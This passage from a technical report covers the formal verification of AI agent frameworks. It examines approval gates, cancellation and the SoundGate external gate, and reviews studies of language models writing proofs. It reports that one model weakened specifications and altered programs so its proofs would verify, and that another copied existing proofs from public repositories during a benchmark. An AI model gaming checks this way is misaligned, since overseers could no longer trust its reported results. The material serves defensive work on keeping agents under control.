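LangGraph runs nodes in rounds called super-steps, and nodes in the same super-step can run in parallel. Its own step limit, 10,007 by default in recent versions, counts super-steps rather than individual node runs. If a node produces a list of 500 customers, LangGraph can run another node once for each of them, all in the next super-step. An agent proved to stay within this limit could therefore still make a very large number of tool calls and spend a lot of money.

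Resuming a paused run can also repeat an action. A LangGraph node pauses for human input by calling the `interrupt` function. LangChain warns that the node restarts from its beginning when the run resumes, so any code before the call runs again. If a refund node emails the customer, asks a manager for approval and then makes the payment, the customer will receive the email twice. LangChain advises developers to put such effects after the pause or make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. A retry can cause the same problem if a node fails after acting but before finishing.

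The repetition can also make the agent's records wrong. A node updates the shared state when it returns, and the interrupted node did not return the first time. If the node counts its emails in that state, the count will be one when the customer received two. A proof that the recorded count never exceeds one could still be correct. Repetition matters less for the workspace rule, because reading a permitted file twice is still permitted, but it can push total refunds over a cap.

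The table compares the two frameworks against all four conditions. It does not cover OpenClaw or Hermes Agent, which Moon and Varshney name among recent production frameworks.

| Condition | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | OpenClaw and Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every effect uses one interface | No: nodes and edges can run any code | No: function tools can run any code, and hosted tools act elsewhere | unchecked |
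| Actions are narrow | Up to the developer | Not with the shell or computer-use tools | unchecked |
| The tools stay the same | Not if the developer changes the graph while a run is paused | Not with tool search, or if an MCP server changes its tools | unchecked |
| Steps happen one at a time | No: nodes can run in parallel, and resumption repeats code | No: one model turn can contain parallel tool calls | unchecked |

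A developer could still meet these conditions in one application by sending every effect through a single dispatcher, turning off parallel calls, and leaving out the shell and MCP. The proof would then apply to that restricted application.

### What happens when someone tries to stop an agent

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the fourth condition directly. Khan, an independent researcher, examined the features that frameworks provide for stopping an agent: approval gates, cancellation and timeouts. An operator might reasonably expect four things of them:

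1. While a run waits for a decision, none of its actions that need approval takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action still takes effect at most once.
4. After the framework reports that a run has stopped, nothing more from that run takes effect.

No framework formally guarantees these rules. Khan inferred them from the features' names and documentation, and presents violations as mismatches with what operators expect, which may or may not be bugs.

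The tests used small programs without a language model, so the results don't depend on any model's behaviour. In each program, a tool wrote to a log at the moment its effect would have become irrevocable. Before running the test, Khan specified which log entry would count as a violation. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

| Framework | Acted during an approval pause | Repeated an action on resuming | Acted after cancellation | Acted after reporting a timeout |
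|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | yes | yes | yes, on a worker thread | yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | yes | no | yes, on a worker thread | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | yes | no | yes, on a worker thread | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | yes | no | yes, on a worker thread | no |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | has no gate before actions | not tested | yes | no, but it reported the timeout only after the action finished |

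The frameworks that avoided repeating actions kept a record of completed work. The OpenAI SDK does not allow a timeout on a tool that it couldn't interrupt safely. These failures can therefore be avoided, at least individually.

The first column describes what Khan calls a sibling leak. Suppose an agent requests both a refund and a message telling the customer that the money is on its way in the same step. The refund needs approval, so its branch pauses, but the message still goes out. If a manager then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it.

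Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions take effect while a run waits for approval. All 577 actions in the same super-step as the approval gate took effect. None of the 363 actions downstream of the gate did, and neither did any of the 331 on parallel branches that LangGraph had scheduled for a later super-step.

### How often the leak would matter

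Khan next connected live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that tended to trigger the leak. A run counted as a leak if the consequential action took effect during the approval pause. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. Of the 300 runs with each model, 133 leaked with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. Whenever a model requested the consequential action alongside a harmless lookup, the action leaked.

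That last result depends on Khan's graph, which put the approval request and the consequential action on separate branches. LangChain's documentation also describes placing the request inside the tool. A refund tool that requests approval before it pays should wait, as the 363 downstream actions did. The 215 leaks are therefore evidence about agents that run the approval request and the action in parallel. Other actions in the same step, such as the message to the customer, can still go ahead with either design.

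Ordinary tasks triggered the problem less often. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude made 71 sets of tool calls that included an action needing approval, and none of those sets also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in nine of its 52 sets. It also did so in all 500 runs of five tasks that naturally called for two such actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team. Khan concludes that the gap is mostly latent. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, so these rates may not hold for newer models.

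Khan found 13 relevant failures in the public issue trackers of three frameworks. Six involved repeated work and two involved cancellation. The other five concerned parallel approval requests, but none described an action taking effect while someone was still deciding. Operators might not notice if this happened, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it doesn't.

Switching to a more robust engine solves only part of the problem. Khan ran similar tests on Temporal, which records completed work so that a workflow can survive crashes. Temporal didn't repeat an action after a restart, but a parallel action still took effect while the workflow was waiting for approval. Temporal doesn't guarantee that parallel actions will wait, and its documentation describes cancellation as cooperative.

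A proof like PocketFlow's could miss the leak even with an added approval rule. In a model with one action per step, nothing else happens while the loop waits, so the proof would succeed. The model would expose the leak only if it had separate steps for starting a tool, pausing a branch, receiving a decision and completing an effect, and allowed them in any order that the real scheduler permits.

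### A gate outside the framework

If branches can act independently and an approval request pauses only its own branch, a framework designer has three options. The framework can make the other branches wait, which loses some parallelism. It can let them act, which allows the leak. Or it can require permission for every action from a component that the step's scheduler doesn't control.

Khan took the last option and built SoundGate, a small Rust program that runs outside the framework. A wrapper around each tool sends the gate three things: the run's identifier, a key for the action and whether the action needs approval. The key must stay the same if the framework repeats the action, so `refund:1042` would work but a new random number would not. In outline, the published algorithm is:

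```
Submit(run, key, needs_approval):
  if run is cancelled          -> refuse
  if (run, key) was released   -> refuse as a duplicate
  if (run, key) was rejected   -> refuse
  if needs_approval            -> hold until someone decides
  otherwise                    -> record as released, and release
```

The tool acts only after the gate releases the action. The gate has four properties, which correspond to the four expectations:

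- **Hold until decided:** the gate does not release an action that needs approval before someone approves it.
- **Reject:** a rejected action stays rejected, even if the framework submits it again.
- **Release once:** the gate releases each combination of run and key at most once.
- **Fence after cancellation:** the gate refuses every later action from a cancelled run.

The gate blocked all the violations that Khan had measured, including the 215 leaks. But it holds only the actions that the developer has marked as needing approval. If the developer marks the refund but not the message to the customer, the gate releases the message immediately. The proofs don't cover whether the developer marked the right actions.

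The gate also depends on every tool using the wrapper, which is the effect exclusivity assumption. Because a developer can forget to use the 22-line Python wrapper, Khan ran the integrations for all five Python frameworks in a Linux network environment where the gate was the only reachable destination. An unwrapped tool that tried to connect elsewhere failed with a visible error. Effects through files or shared memory need other Linux controls.

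This confinement replaces developers' discipline with enforcement by the kernel, which nobody has proved correct. The tested tools only wrote log entries, so they did not need to reach an outside service. A real payment tool confined this way could not contact the payment service, so something outside the confined process would have to make the payment after the gate released it.

In 20 τ-bench retail conversations, the gate released all 20 of the agent's consequential actions and added only about one millisecond to each. Every action was approved immediately, so the test doesn't measure how much a human reviewer would slow the agent down.

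### What each verification tool examined

SoundGate has been verified more extensively than most agent software, but much of that verification covers a model of the gate. The model uses Verus and TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems. TLC is the model checker for TLA+, and TLAPS is its proof system. Loom tests small concurrent Rust programs by running them under every permitted ordering of their threads.

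| Tool | What it examined | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | A model that mirrors the Rust code | One operation at a time | 11 items verified |
| TLC | A TLA+ model of concurrent requests | Up to four runs with three keys each | No violation in 74,805,201 states |
| TLAPS | The same TLA+ model | Any number of runs and keys | All 68 obligations proved |
| Loom | The deployed Rust gate | Three small programs with two competing threads | No failures |
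| Differential harness | The deployed Rust gate and an executable copy of the Verus model | 12 million random operations, and every state of a small case | No differences |

Khan used Verus to verify only the model, not the gate's actual code, although Verus can verify Rust programs. The deployed gate stores its records in collections from Rust's standard library, so verifying it directly would require a formal model of those collections.

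The TLA+ proof rests on an invariant with three parts. Let *H*, *R* and *J* be the sets of held, released and rejected actions:

- *R* ∩ *J* = ∅
- *H* ∩ (*R* ∪ *J*) = ∅
- a closed run has no actions in any of the three sets.

Closing a run deletes its records to save memory, and the gate then refuses anything else from that run. TLAPS checks that every operation preserves the invariant. For example, approving an action moves it from *H* to *R*. By the second condition, the action was not already in *R*, so the gate had not released it before. It was not in *J* either, so *R* and *J* still share no actions.

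TLC reaches the same conclusion for a small number of runs. Its published state counts match the formula

(4ᵏ + 3ᵏ + 2)ʳ

for *r* runs with *k* keys each. In an open run, each key may be new, held, released or rejected. Cancelling the run drops its held actions, which leaves three possibilities per key. A closed run has no records for its keys, and the remaining two states depend on whether someone had also cancelled it. Two runs with two keys give 27² = 729 states, and four runs with three keys give 93⁴ = 74,805,201. Each run contributes its own factor because runs share no state, so checking more of them mostly repeats the same work. The TLAPS proof removes the limit altogether.

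The evidence about how the deployed code behaves under concurrency comes from Loom tests. In one test, two decisions about the same held action arrive at once, and only one of them releases it, whichever thread goes first. The tests cover the gate's core, which is protected by a lock that admits one thread at a time, but they don't cover larger numbers of threads.

The differential harness tests the Rust code against the Verus model, as Cedar's developers test their Rust code against a Lean model. After every random operation, it compares the two versions' answers and their lists of released, rejected, held, cancelled and closed items. The random tests used only 48 combinations of run and key, so that repeated keys and conflicting decisions would be common. The harness found no difference in 12 million operations, which suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in four million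 operations drawn this way would produce one.

For two runs with two keys each, Khan also tried all 20 operations in each of the 729 states, and the two versions agreed in every case. But the harness uses a hand-written copy of the Verus model, so a copying mistake could hide a difference between the verified model and the Rust code.

### Defects in the gate

Khan reports that this work exposed two defects in the gate, but names different pairs in different parts of the paper. One part describes a mix-up between runs that used the same key, and an ordering error when the gate deleted old records. Another describes an action that the gate could release twice, and a late rejection of an action it had already released.

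The double release violated the invariant's second condition. For example, the framework could resubmit a refund that the gate was already holding, but mark it as not needing approval. The original gate would release the refund and leave it on the held list. The refund would then be in both *H* and *R*, and a later approval would release it again. Random testing found this defect. Model checking found the late rejection, which put an action in both *R* and *J*, and Verus flagged the same operation.

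In the corrected gate, a held action stays on hold when the framework submits it again. The published algorithm has no line that does this, so an engineer who rebuilt the gate from the paper alone would probably reintroduce the defect.

To check that the tests could detect a faulty gate, Khan introduced five errors into the code. The differential harness caught four, and Loom caught the fifth, which had an effect only when a decision and a cancellation arrived together.

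Khan calls the comparison between the Rust program and the verified model "refinement evidence, not a mechanized refinement proof". An attempt to check the Rust code with Kani, another verification tool, failed because the standard library's collections made the search too large. The trusted base therefore includes the Rust compiler, the standard library, the network code and the file system.

SoundGate's proofs allow for concurrency, but only testing connects them to the code that runs. Its strengths and gaps are roughly the reverse of the verified PocketFlow's.

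### Two failures that developers reported

In one of the issue-tracker reports Khan collected, a LlamaIndex user described a workflow handler that ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. Khan also reported a LangGraph fault in which a crash while the framework was saving its state could make a node run again and repeat its external effects. Several other developers reproduced the fault.

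The PocketFlow proof would not have applied to the LlamaIndex failure, because the proof's model has no concurrent work that could continue after a run is cancelled. SoundGate would have rejected any action that the handler submitted after the gate received notice of the cancellation, but it would not have stopped the handler's computation.

In the LangGraph case, the framework's records no longer matched what the agent had done. A framework proof could cover this only if its model allowed a crash between any two operations, including between an action and its record. SoundGate has an option to write each release to disk before telling the tool to proceed. After a restart, it would recognise the repeated action by its key and refuse it.

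This prevents a second payment, but the first one may never go out. If the tool crashes after the gate releases a refund but before sending the payment, the gate will block the next attempt as a duplicate. Someone would then have to check the payment service's records to find out whether the customer had been paid.

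## The work needed to verify a production framework

PocketFlow has about 100 lines of code, and its verified loop accepts four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney name LangChain as a natural next target, and write that the engineering test is whether their approach scales to dozens of action variants and richer dispatch logic. Anyone verifying a production framework has to choose a small core, give it a fixed interface, describe the libraries and concurrency it depends on, write the proof, and keep the proof valid as the code changes.

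### Choosing the core and fixing its interface

The core should contain every decision that the policy depends on and little else. In the small agent, that means the path check, the tool allowlist, the step counter and the code that emits events. Prompt formatting can stay outside it, because a mistake there only changes which actions the model requests. Code that retries a failed tool call has to be in the core, because a retry can repeat the call's effect.

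The design of the interface affects both the strength of the guarantee and the length of the proof. With a single variant `Call(tool, argument)`, a developer can add tools without adding proof cases. But a policy that receives only a tool name and a string can do little more than check the name. A separate variant `Refund(customer, amount)` lets the policy cap the amount, but someone then has to prove that the loop enforces the cap.

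It helps to settle the contract before attempting a proof, because a random test may expose a mistake in the contract in seconds, whereas a failed proof can take much longer to diagnose. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step workflow that follows this order under human supervision. An agent generates Python and Dafny implementations from the same pseudocode and contract, and the contract is tested on randomized inputs. The agent then writes loop invariants and a proof draft, revises the file until all of it verifies, and audits it for implicit assumptions.

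### How the number of proof cases grows

Proving an invariant means showing that every action preserves it, so four action variants and three invariants give 12 cases. The table shows these cases for a version of the small agent that can also ask the user a question.

| Action | Reads stay in the workspace | Tools are on the allowlist | Steps stay within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| read a file | needs the path check | list unchanged | needs the counter check |
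| call a tool | list unchanged | needs the name check | needs the counter check |
| ask the user | list unchanged | list unchanged | needs the counter check |
| finish | list unchanged | list unchanged | needs the counter check |

Half of these cases are trivial because the action doesn't touch the list in question, and Dafny can usually prove such cases without help.

With 40 variants and ten invariants, a proof would have 400 cases. This number is only an illustration, because the cases differ greatly in difficulty and a proof also needs supporting facts, such as the five that the PocketFlow proof carries from step to step.

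Midspiral's *LemmaScript (Tech Preview)*, which documents a tool for verifying TypeScript, includes a real project of similar size. The project is a shared to-do application with 28 actions and a 16-part invariant. That makes 448 combinations of action and part, but the proof has only 123 lemmas, some of which establish other properties. The application is not agent software, but it suggests that a few hundred cases are manageable.

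Midspiral's charmchat, a backend for coordinating AI agents, shows how uneven the work can be. Dafny takes less than a second to verify a function that checks whether a result is empty. Another function loops over changing data to put tasks in an order that respects their dependencies. Its proof needed 23 helper lemmas and 115 loop invariants, and Dafny had to check 736 separate conditions.

### Libraries and concurrency

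A production framework calls libraries for parsing, storage and network requests, and the proof needs a contract for each one the core uses. If nobody has verified a library, its contract is an assumption. Even SoundGate's proofs leave out the standard Rust collections that hold its records. Developers can reduce the number of assumptions by calling a library outside the core and passing in the result, as long as the core checks whatever the policy depends on.

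Concurrency requires smaller steps. In the earlier example of two branches sharing a step counter, which stood at 2 with a limit of 3, both could pass the check before either raised the counter. To reason about this, let `passed` be the number of branches that have passed the check but not yet raised the counter. The invariant becomes

`step_count + passed <= max_steps`.

When the first branch passes its check, the sum rises to 3. When the second passes, it rises to 4, so the invariant fails and the verifier rejects the code. The fix is to compare `step_count + passed` with the limit. The proof then has two short cases:

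- **Passing the check** adds one to `passed`, but only if the sum was below the limit, so the sum is still at most `max_steps`.
- **Raising the counter** adds one to `step_count` and subtracts one from `passed`, so the sum doesn't change.

Checking that each step preserves the invariants works for any number of branches, provided that nothing interrupts a step halfway, and the proof doesn't have to list the possible orders of steps. But the invariants have to cover half-finished actions, and there are more steps to check. If each of 40 actions has four steps (starting, pausing, receiving a decision and completing), checking ten invariants against every step takes 1,600 cases.

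### Verifying TypeScript with LemmaScript

Most agent frameworks are in Python or TypeScript, which have less mature tools for deductive verification than Dafny or Rust. LemmaScript lets developers keep their TypeScript and add specifications as comments. For the small agent, this might look like:

```
//@ type steps nat
//@ type maxSteps nat
//@ ensures \result ==> steps < maxSteps
function mayContinue(steps: number, maxSteps: number): boolean {
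  return steps < maxSteps;
}
```

LemmaScript generates a Dafny or Lean version of the function, and a person or a language model adds whatever the proof needs. The TypeScript compiler ignores the comments, so the program that runs is the original one. The developers wanted the proved code to match the running code more closely, without adding Dafny's runtime to existing projects, according to their newsletter, Midspiral's *[Update] LemmaScript, Discord, BugBash, and more!*.

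PocketFlow's proof relies on a compiler from Dafny to Python, and LemmaScript's proofs rely on a translation in the other direction, which can go wrong too. In the example, `nat` means a whole number of any size, but JavaScript stores ordinary numbers as floating-point values, which cannot represent every whole number above 2⁵³. The difference is harmless for a step counter but could matter for identifiers or money. LemmaScript also allows explicit assumptions, and Midspiral used some to describe code the tool couldn't model.

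Several of the case studies concern agent software:

| Project | What it is | What Midspiral reports proving |
|---|---|---|
| opencode | coding agent | properties of nine functions in its permission system and patch parser |
| pi | agent harness | shortening the history never leaves a tool result without its request |
| Flue | agent harness | properties of its crash-recovery and history-shortening functions |
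| henri | coding agent | properties of its permission gate, conversation format and configuration |
| Guardians | checker for agent workflows | a modelled version of the checker never accepts an unsafe plan |

The work on opencode addressed a known bug that let subagents edit files when the main agent was only supposed to plan. The property proved for pi matters because model providers reject conversations that contain a tool result without the matching request.

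henri comes closest to a verified framework. Its running program imports the verified permission gate and, according to Midspiral, consults it before every tool call. The gate allows some actions on files in the current folder automatically, and the proof shows that no path allowed in this way leads outside the folder after resolving `.` and `..`. This is stronger than the printed PocketFlow rule, which checks only how a path begins. Symbolic links may still be a problem, because Node's standard `resolve` function doesn't follow them. The listed theorems cover what the gate decides and not whether every tool call reaches it.

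These reports come from LemmaScript's own developers, who describe the tool as a preview. On the Manifund fundraising page *Making sure that the code AI pushes to the Internet is safe*, they count more than 20 case studies and say that some projects may need refactoring before LemmaScript can verify them.

### Translating Python

Nagini, the tool VeriGuard uses for its policies, verifies Python directly. A language model can instead translate the Python into a language with stronger verification tools. Danial and Khan (2026) tested this approach in *TrustedCode* on ten small functions. Claude Sonnet 4 added types to each function and translated it into WhyML, the language of the Why3 verifier, along with a specification. An automatic solver then tried to prove the result. If that failed, the model received the errors and could revise its translation up to ten times.

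The functions with only if-else statements took 1.5 tries on average, those with for-loops took 4, and those with while-loops took 5.5. Bubble sort was never verified. About half of the errors came from gaps in knowledge, mainly of Why3's libraries, and about 30% came from syntax. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The successful proofs are more worrying. Danial and Khan found that the model fell back on the simplest specification when it couldn't prove a complex one. It also changed the programs. A function that summed an array verified only after the model replaced its loop with recursion, and binary search verified after the model replaced floating-point numbers with integers. Why3 checked the WhyML programs, so its proofs do not establish that the original Python functions are correct. If a translation simplified a framework's retry logic, it could remove the bug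 that the proof was supposed to find.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a pipeline from Python to Dafny that prevents the agent from altering its translation of the program while it searches for a proof. The original translation still has to be faithful. *PastaLean* (2026) presents a deterministic translator from Python to Lean, which engineers can test and repair once instead of reviewing a new translation for every function.

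### How much of the proof a model can write

Language models have become very good at proving statements that someone else has written. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, one lemma at a time from Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. An expert can spend hours or days on a single Iris lemma.

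The agent could choose its own approach, but the software around it rejected new imports, unfinished proofs and missing or altered lemmas. After each attempt, Coq checked the proof and returned any error, and the agent could try up to 30 times. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in four core modules and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard library. It also proved all 318 theorems in a library about regular languages, of which earlier systems had proved barely one in eight.

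Human experts had already divided Iris into lemmas and stated each one. Their proofs had also been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training.

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 developed more of the proof's structure. It proved that one stage of the CertiCoq compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The proof has about 7,800 lines of Rocq and took about 96 hours. The model used as a template a similar proof for a related stage, which had taken human experts several months. People gave guidance and reviewed the results but wrote none of the proof. The theorem covers only programs that terminate. The model proved a counterexample showing that the template's method for nonterminating programs did not carry over.

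*SEVERUS* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents could prove the main results of six verified Rust projects as supporting lemmas were removed. Each main result became a "quest". At the first level, the agent had to restore one missing proof. Later levels removed more, until the agent had to prove the main result without any of the project's supporting lemmas. Each attempt was limited to $5, and a checker rejected changes to the executable code or specifications. The agents had no internet access because GPT-6 Sol had copied proofs from the original repositories in an earlier trial.

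GPT-6 Sol solved the final level of 52 of the 60 sampled quests, but it reliably solved only 35% of all levels.

| Project | Levels in the sample | Longest quest, in levels | Final levels solved, out of 10 | Levels solved reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vest | 68 | 11 | 10 | 100% |
| IronKV | 82 | 13 | 10 | 100% |
| PMemLog | 157 | 35 | 10 | 100% |
| NRKernel | 968 | 214 | 5 | 22% |
| TLA-RS | 528 | 237 | 8 | 67% |
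| Anvil | 981 | 894 | 9 | 11% |

The two overall figures differ so much because a few quests are very long. The longest quests in NRKernel, TLA-RS and Anvil contain almost half of the levels in the sample. Sol solved every quest with fewer than 50 levels, and the eight it failed all had at least 86.

The Anvil quest is the most relevant to agent frameworks. Its main theorem is that four controllers sharing a computing cluster are safe and eventually reach a stable state. Sol could reliably prove it only up to level 23 of 894, where nearly all of the original proof was still in place. A larger budget might help, since Sol almost always used the full $5 when it failed. But the cheaper GPT-6 Luna also solved 35% of levels reliably, and it never reached the cap.

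*VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso et al., 2026) tested whether coding agents could repair proofs about concurrent Rust. Many tasks require restoring ghost code, which exists only for the proof and tracks facts such as which thread may use a piece of memory. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 56 to 64 of 75 individual gaps within 20 minutes each. When all the selected proofs in a module were missing at once, they repaired only 5 to 8 of 17 modules. The seven individual gaps that none of the four agents repaired involved atomic operations, which let threads change shared memory without interrupting one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later repaired five of those seven gaps, but only one of the seven modules that remained unsolved.

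### Which results carry over to framework code

The most transferable skill is proving routine preservation cases, which would make up much of the illustrative 400. A presentation by the developers of Lean (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, used Lean to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. Claude handled routine preservation cases and proof repair, while new proof strategies still needed human insight. The work produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

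Paraskevopoulou's result suggests that a finished framework proof could serve as a template for the next. PocketFlow's refinement proof would be an obvious candidate, but Moon and Varshney have published only excerpts of it.

These experiments don't test whether an agent can tell when no proof exists. All of the SeVerus and VerusWeave tasks come from programs that somebody has already verified, so a failure means that the agent didn't find a proof that exists. A framework that nobody has verified may contain bugs that make a proof impossible, and an agent needs to recognise this instead of trying for hours or weakening the specification. The pipeline in *Neuro-Formal Verification* can also try to prove that a program violates its specification, which would help to distinguish a bug from a proof that the agent hasn't found.

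The benchmark programs are also easier to prove correct because they are written in a language designed for verification and what to specify had already been decided. An engineer verifying LangGraph would have to model Python's behaviour, write contracts for its libraries and decide what "paused" should mean when other branches are running. An AI model can help with all of this, but a proof checker can't confirm that the resulting specification expresses what users want.

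### When the code or the prover changes

Some changes to a framework take little work to re-verify. If developers reorganise the code without changing its behaviour at the interface, they can keep the abstract system and the safety policy and revisit only the refinement proof. In the illustration with 40 actions and ten invariants, a new action adds ten cases and a new invariant adds 40. Changing what an existing piece of state means can break the proofs of cases that had already been proved.

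LemmaScript's workflow is designed to keep proofs and code in sync. When the TypeScript changes, the tool regenerates the Dafny version. The developer's proof file may add to the generated file but not change or remove anything in it, so nobody can make a proof succeed by altering the translated program. A check on every proposed code change reruns the proofs and fails if a generated file is out of date. The additions-only rule does not by itself stop a developer from adding an assumption, so reviewers still need to look for added assumptions.

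Updating the prover can also break a proof, even if the code hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) gives an example in SPARK, a verifiable language based on Ada. Seven years after Ochem verified some code for moving data in memory, the code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer verify it. Automatic provers search for proofs using rules of thumb that change between versions, so some proofs become easier to find and others harder. Ochem expected repairing the proof to take several days, but an AI agent did it in about an hour.

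Ochem is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, and this is a single favourable case. But the underlying problem also affected SeVerus. Silva and colleagues had to leave out two published projects because the projects did not verify with any version of Verus the researchers could build. A team can postpone the problem by keeping an old version of the prover, but it then misses bug fixes.

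Models may make maintenance harder as well as easier. Silva and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol's proofs generally contained more duplicated code and intermediate assertions than the originals. The extra assertions may help a prover, but the duplication may force someone to repair the same argument in several places when a definition changes.

### Verifying a gate or the whole framework

A team can limit this work either by verifying a small gate that must approve every outside effect and isolating everything else, or by verifying the framework itself.

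The gate is easier to specify and maintain than the framework. SoundGate's core is small and has no side effects, which is why Khan could apply several proof tools to a model of it. The gate can be written in Rust while the framework stays in Python, and a new release of the framework does not invalidate the gate's proof.

This approach requires isolating the agent, but so does a verified framework, because developers' own code can bypass the dispatch loop. A team that has to isolate the agent anyway gains a lot from placing a verified gate at the only exit.

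The gate can check only the requests it receives. Suppose an agent looks up two customers at once and the framework attaches each result to the wrong request. The agent then refunds $80 to the wrong person. The amount is below the limit and both customers are eligible for refunds, so the gate allows the payment. Ruling out this error requires a proof about the framework's record-keeping, similar to henri's proof that tool requests and results stay paired.

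Verifying the whole framework could cover such errors, along with crash recovery and the requirement that a stopped agent stays stopped. This makes most sense for a small framework with a stable interface, or for a new one whose designers plan for proof from the start. For a large existing framework, it is more practical to build the gate first and then verify the internal functions whose failures the gate cannot detect. The LemmaScript work on pi and Flue shows that developers can do this verification one function at a time.

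The gate needs to stay small for this to work. Each new feature, such as running totals for each customer or rules about the text of shell commands, adds state, libraries and cases that the proof must cover. A gate that has to understand the agent's whole conversation would be about as hard to verify as the framework.
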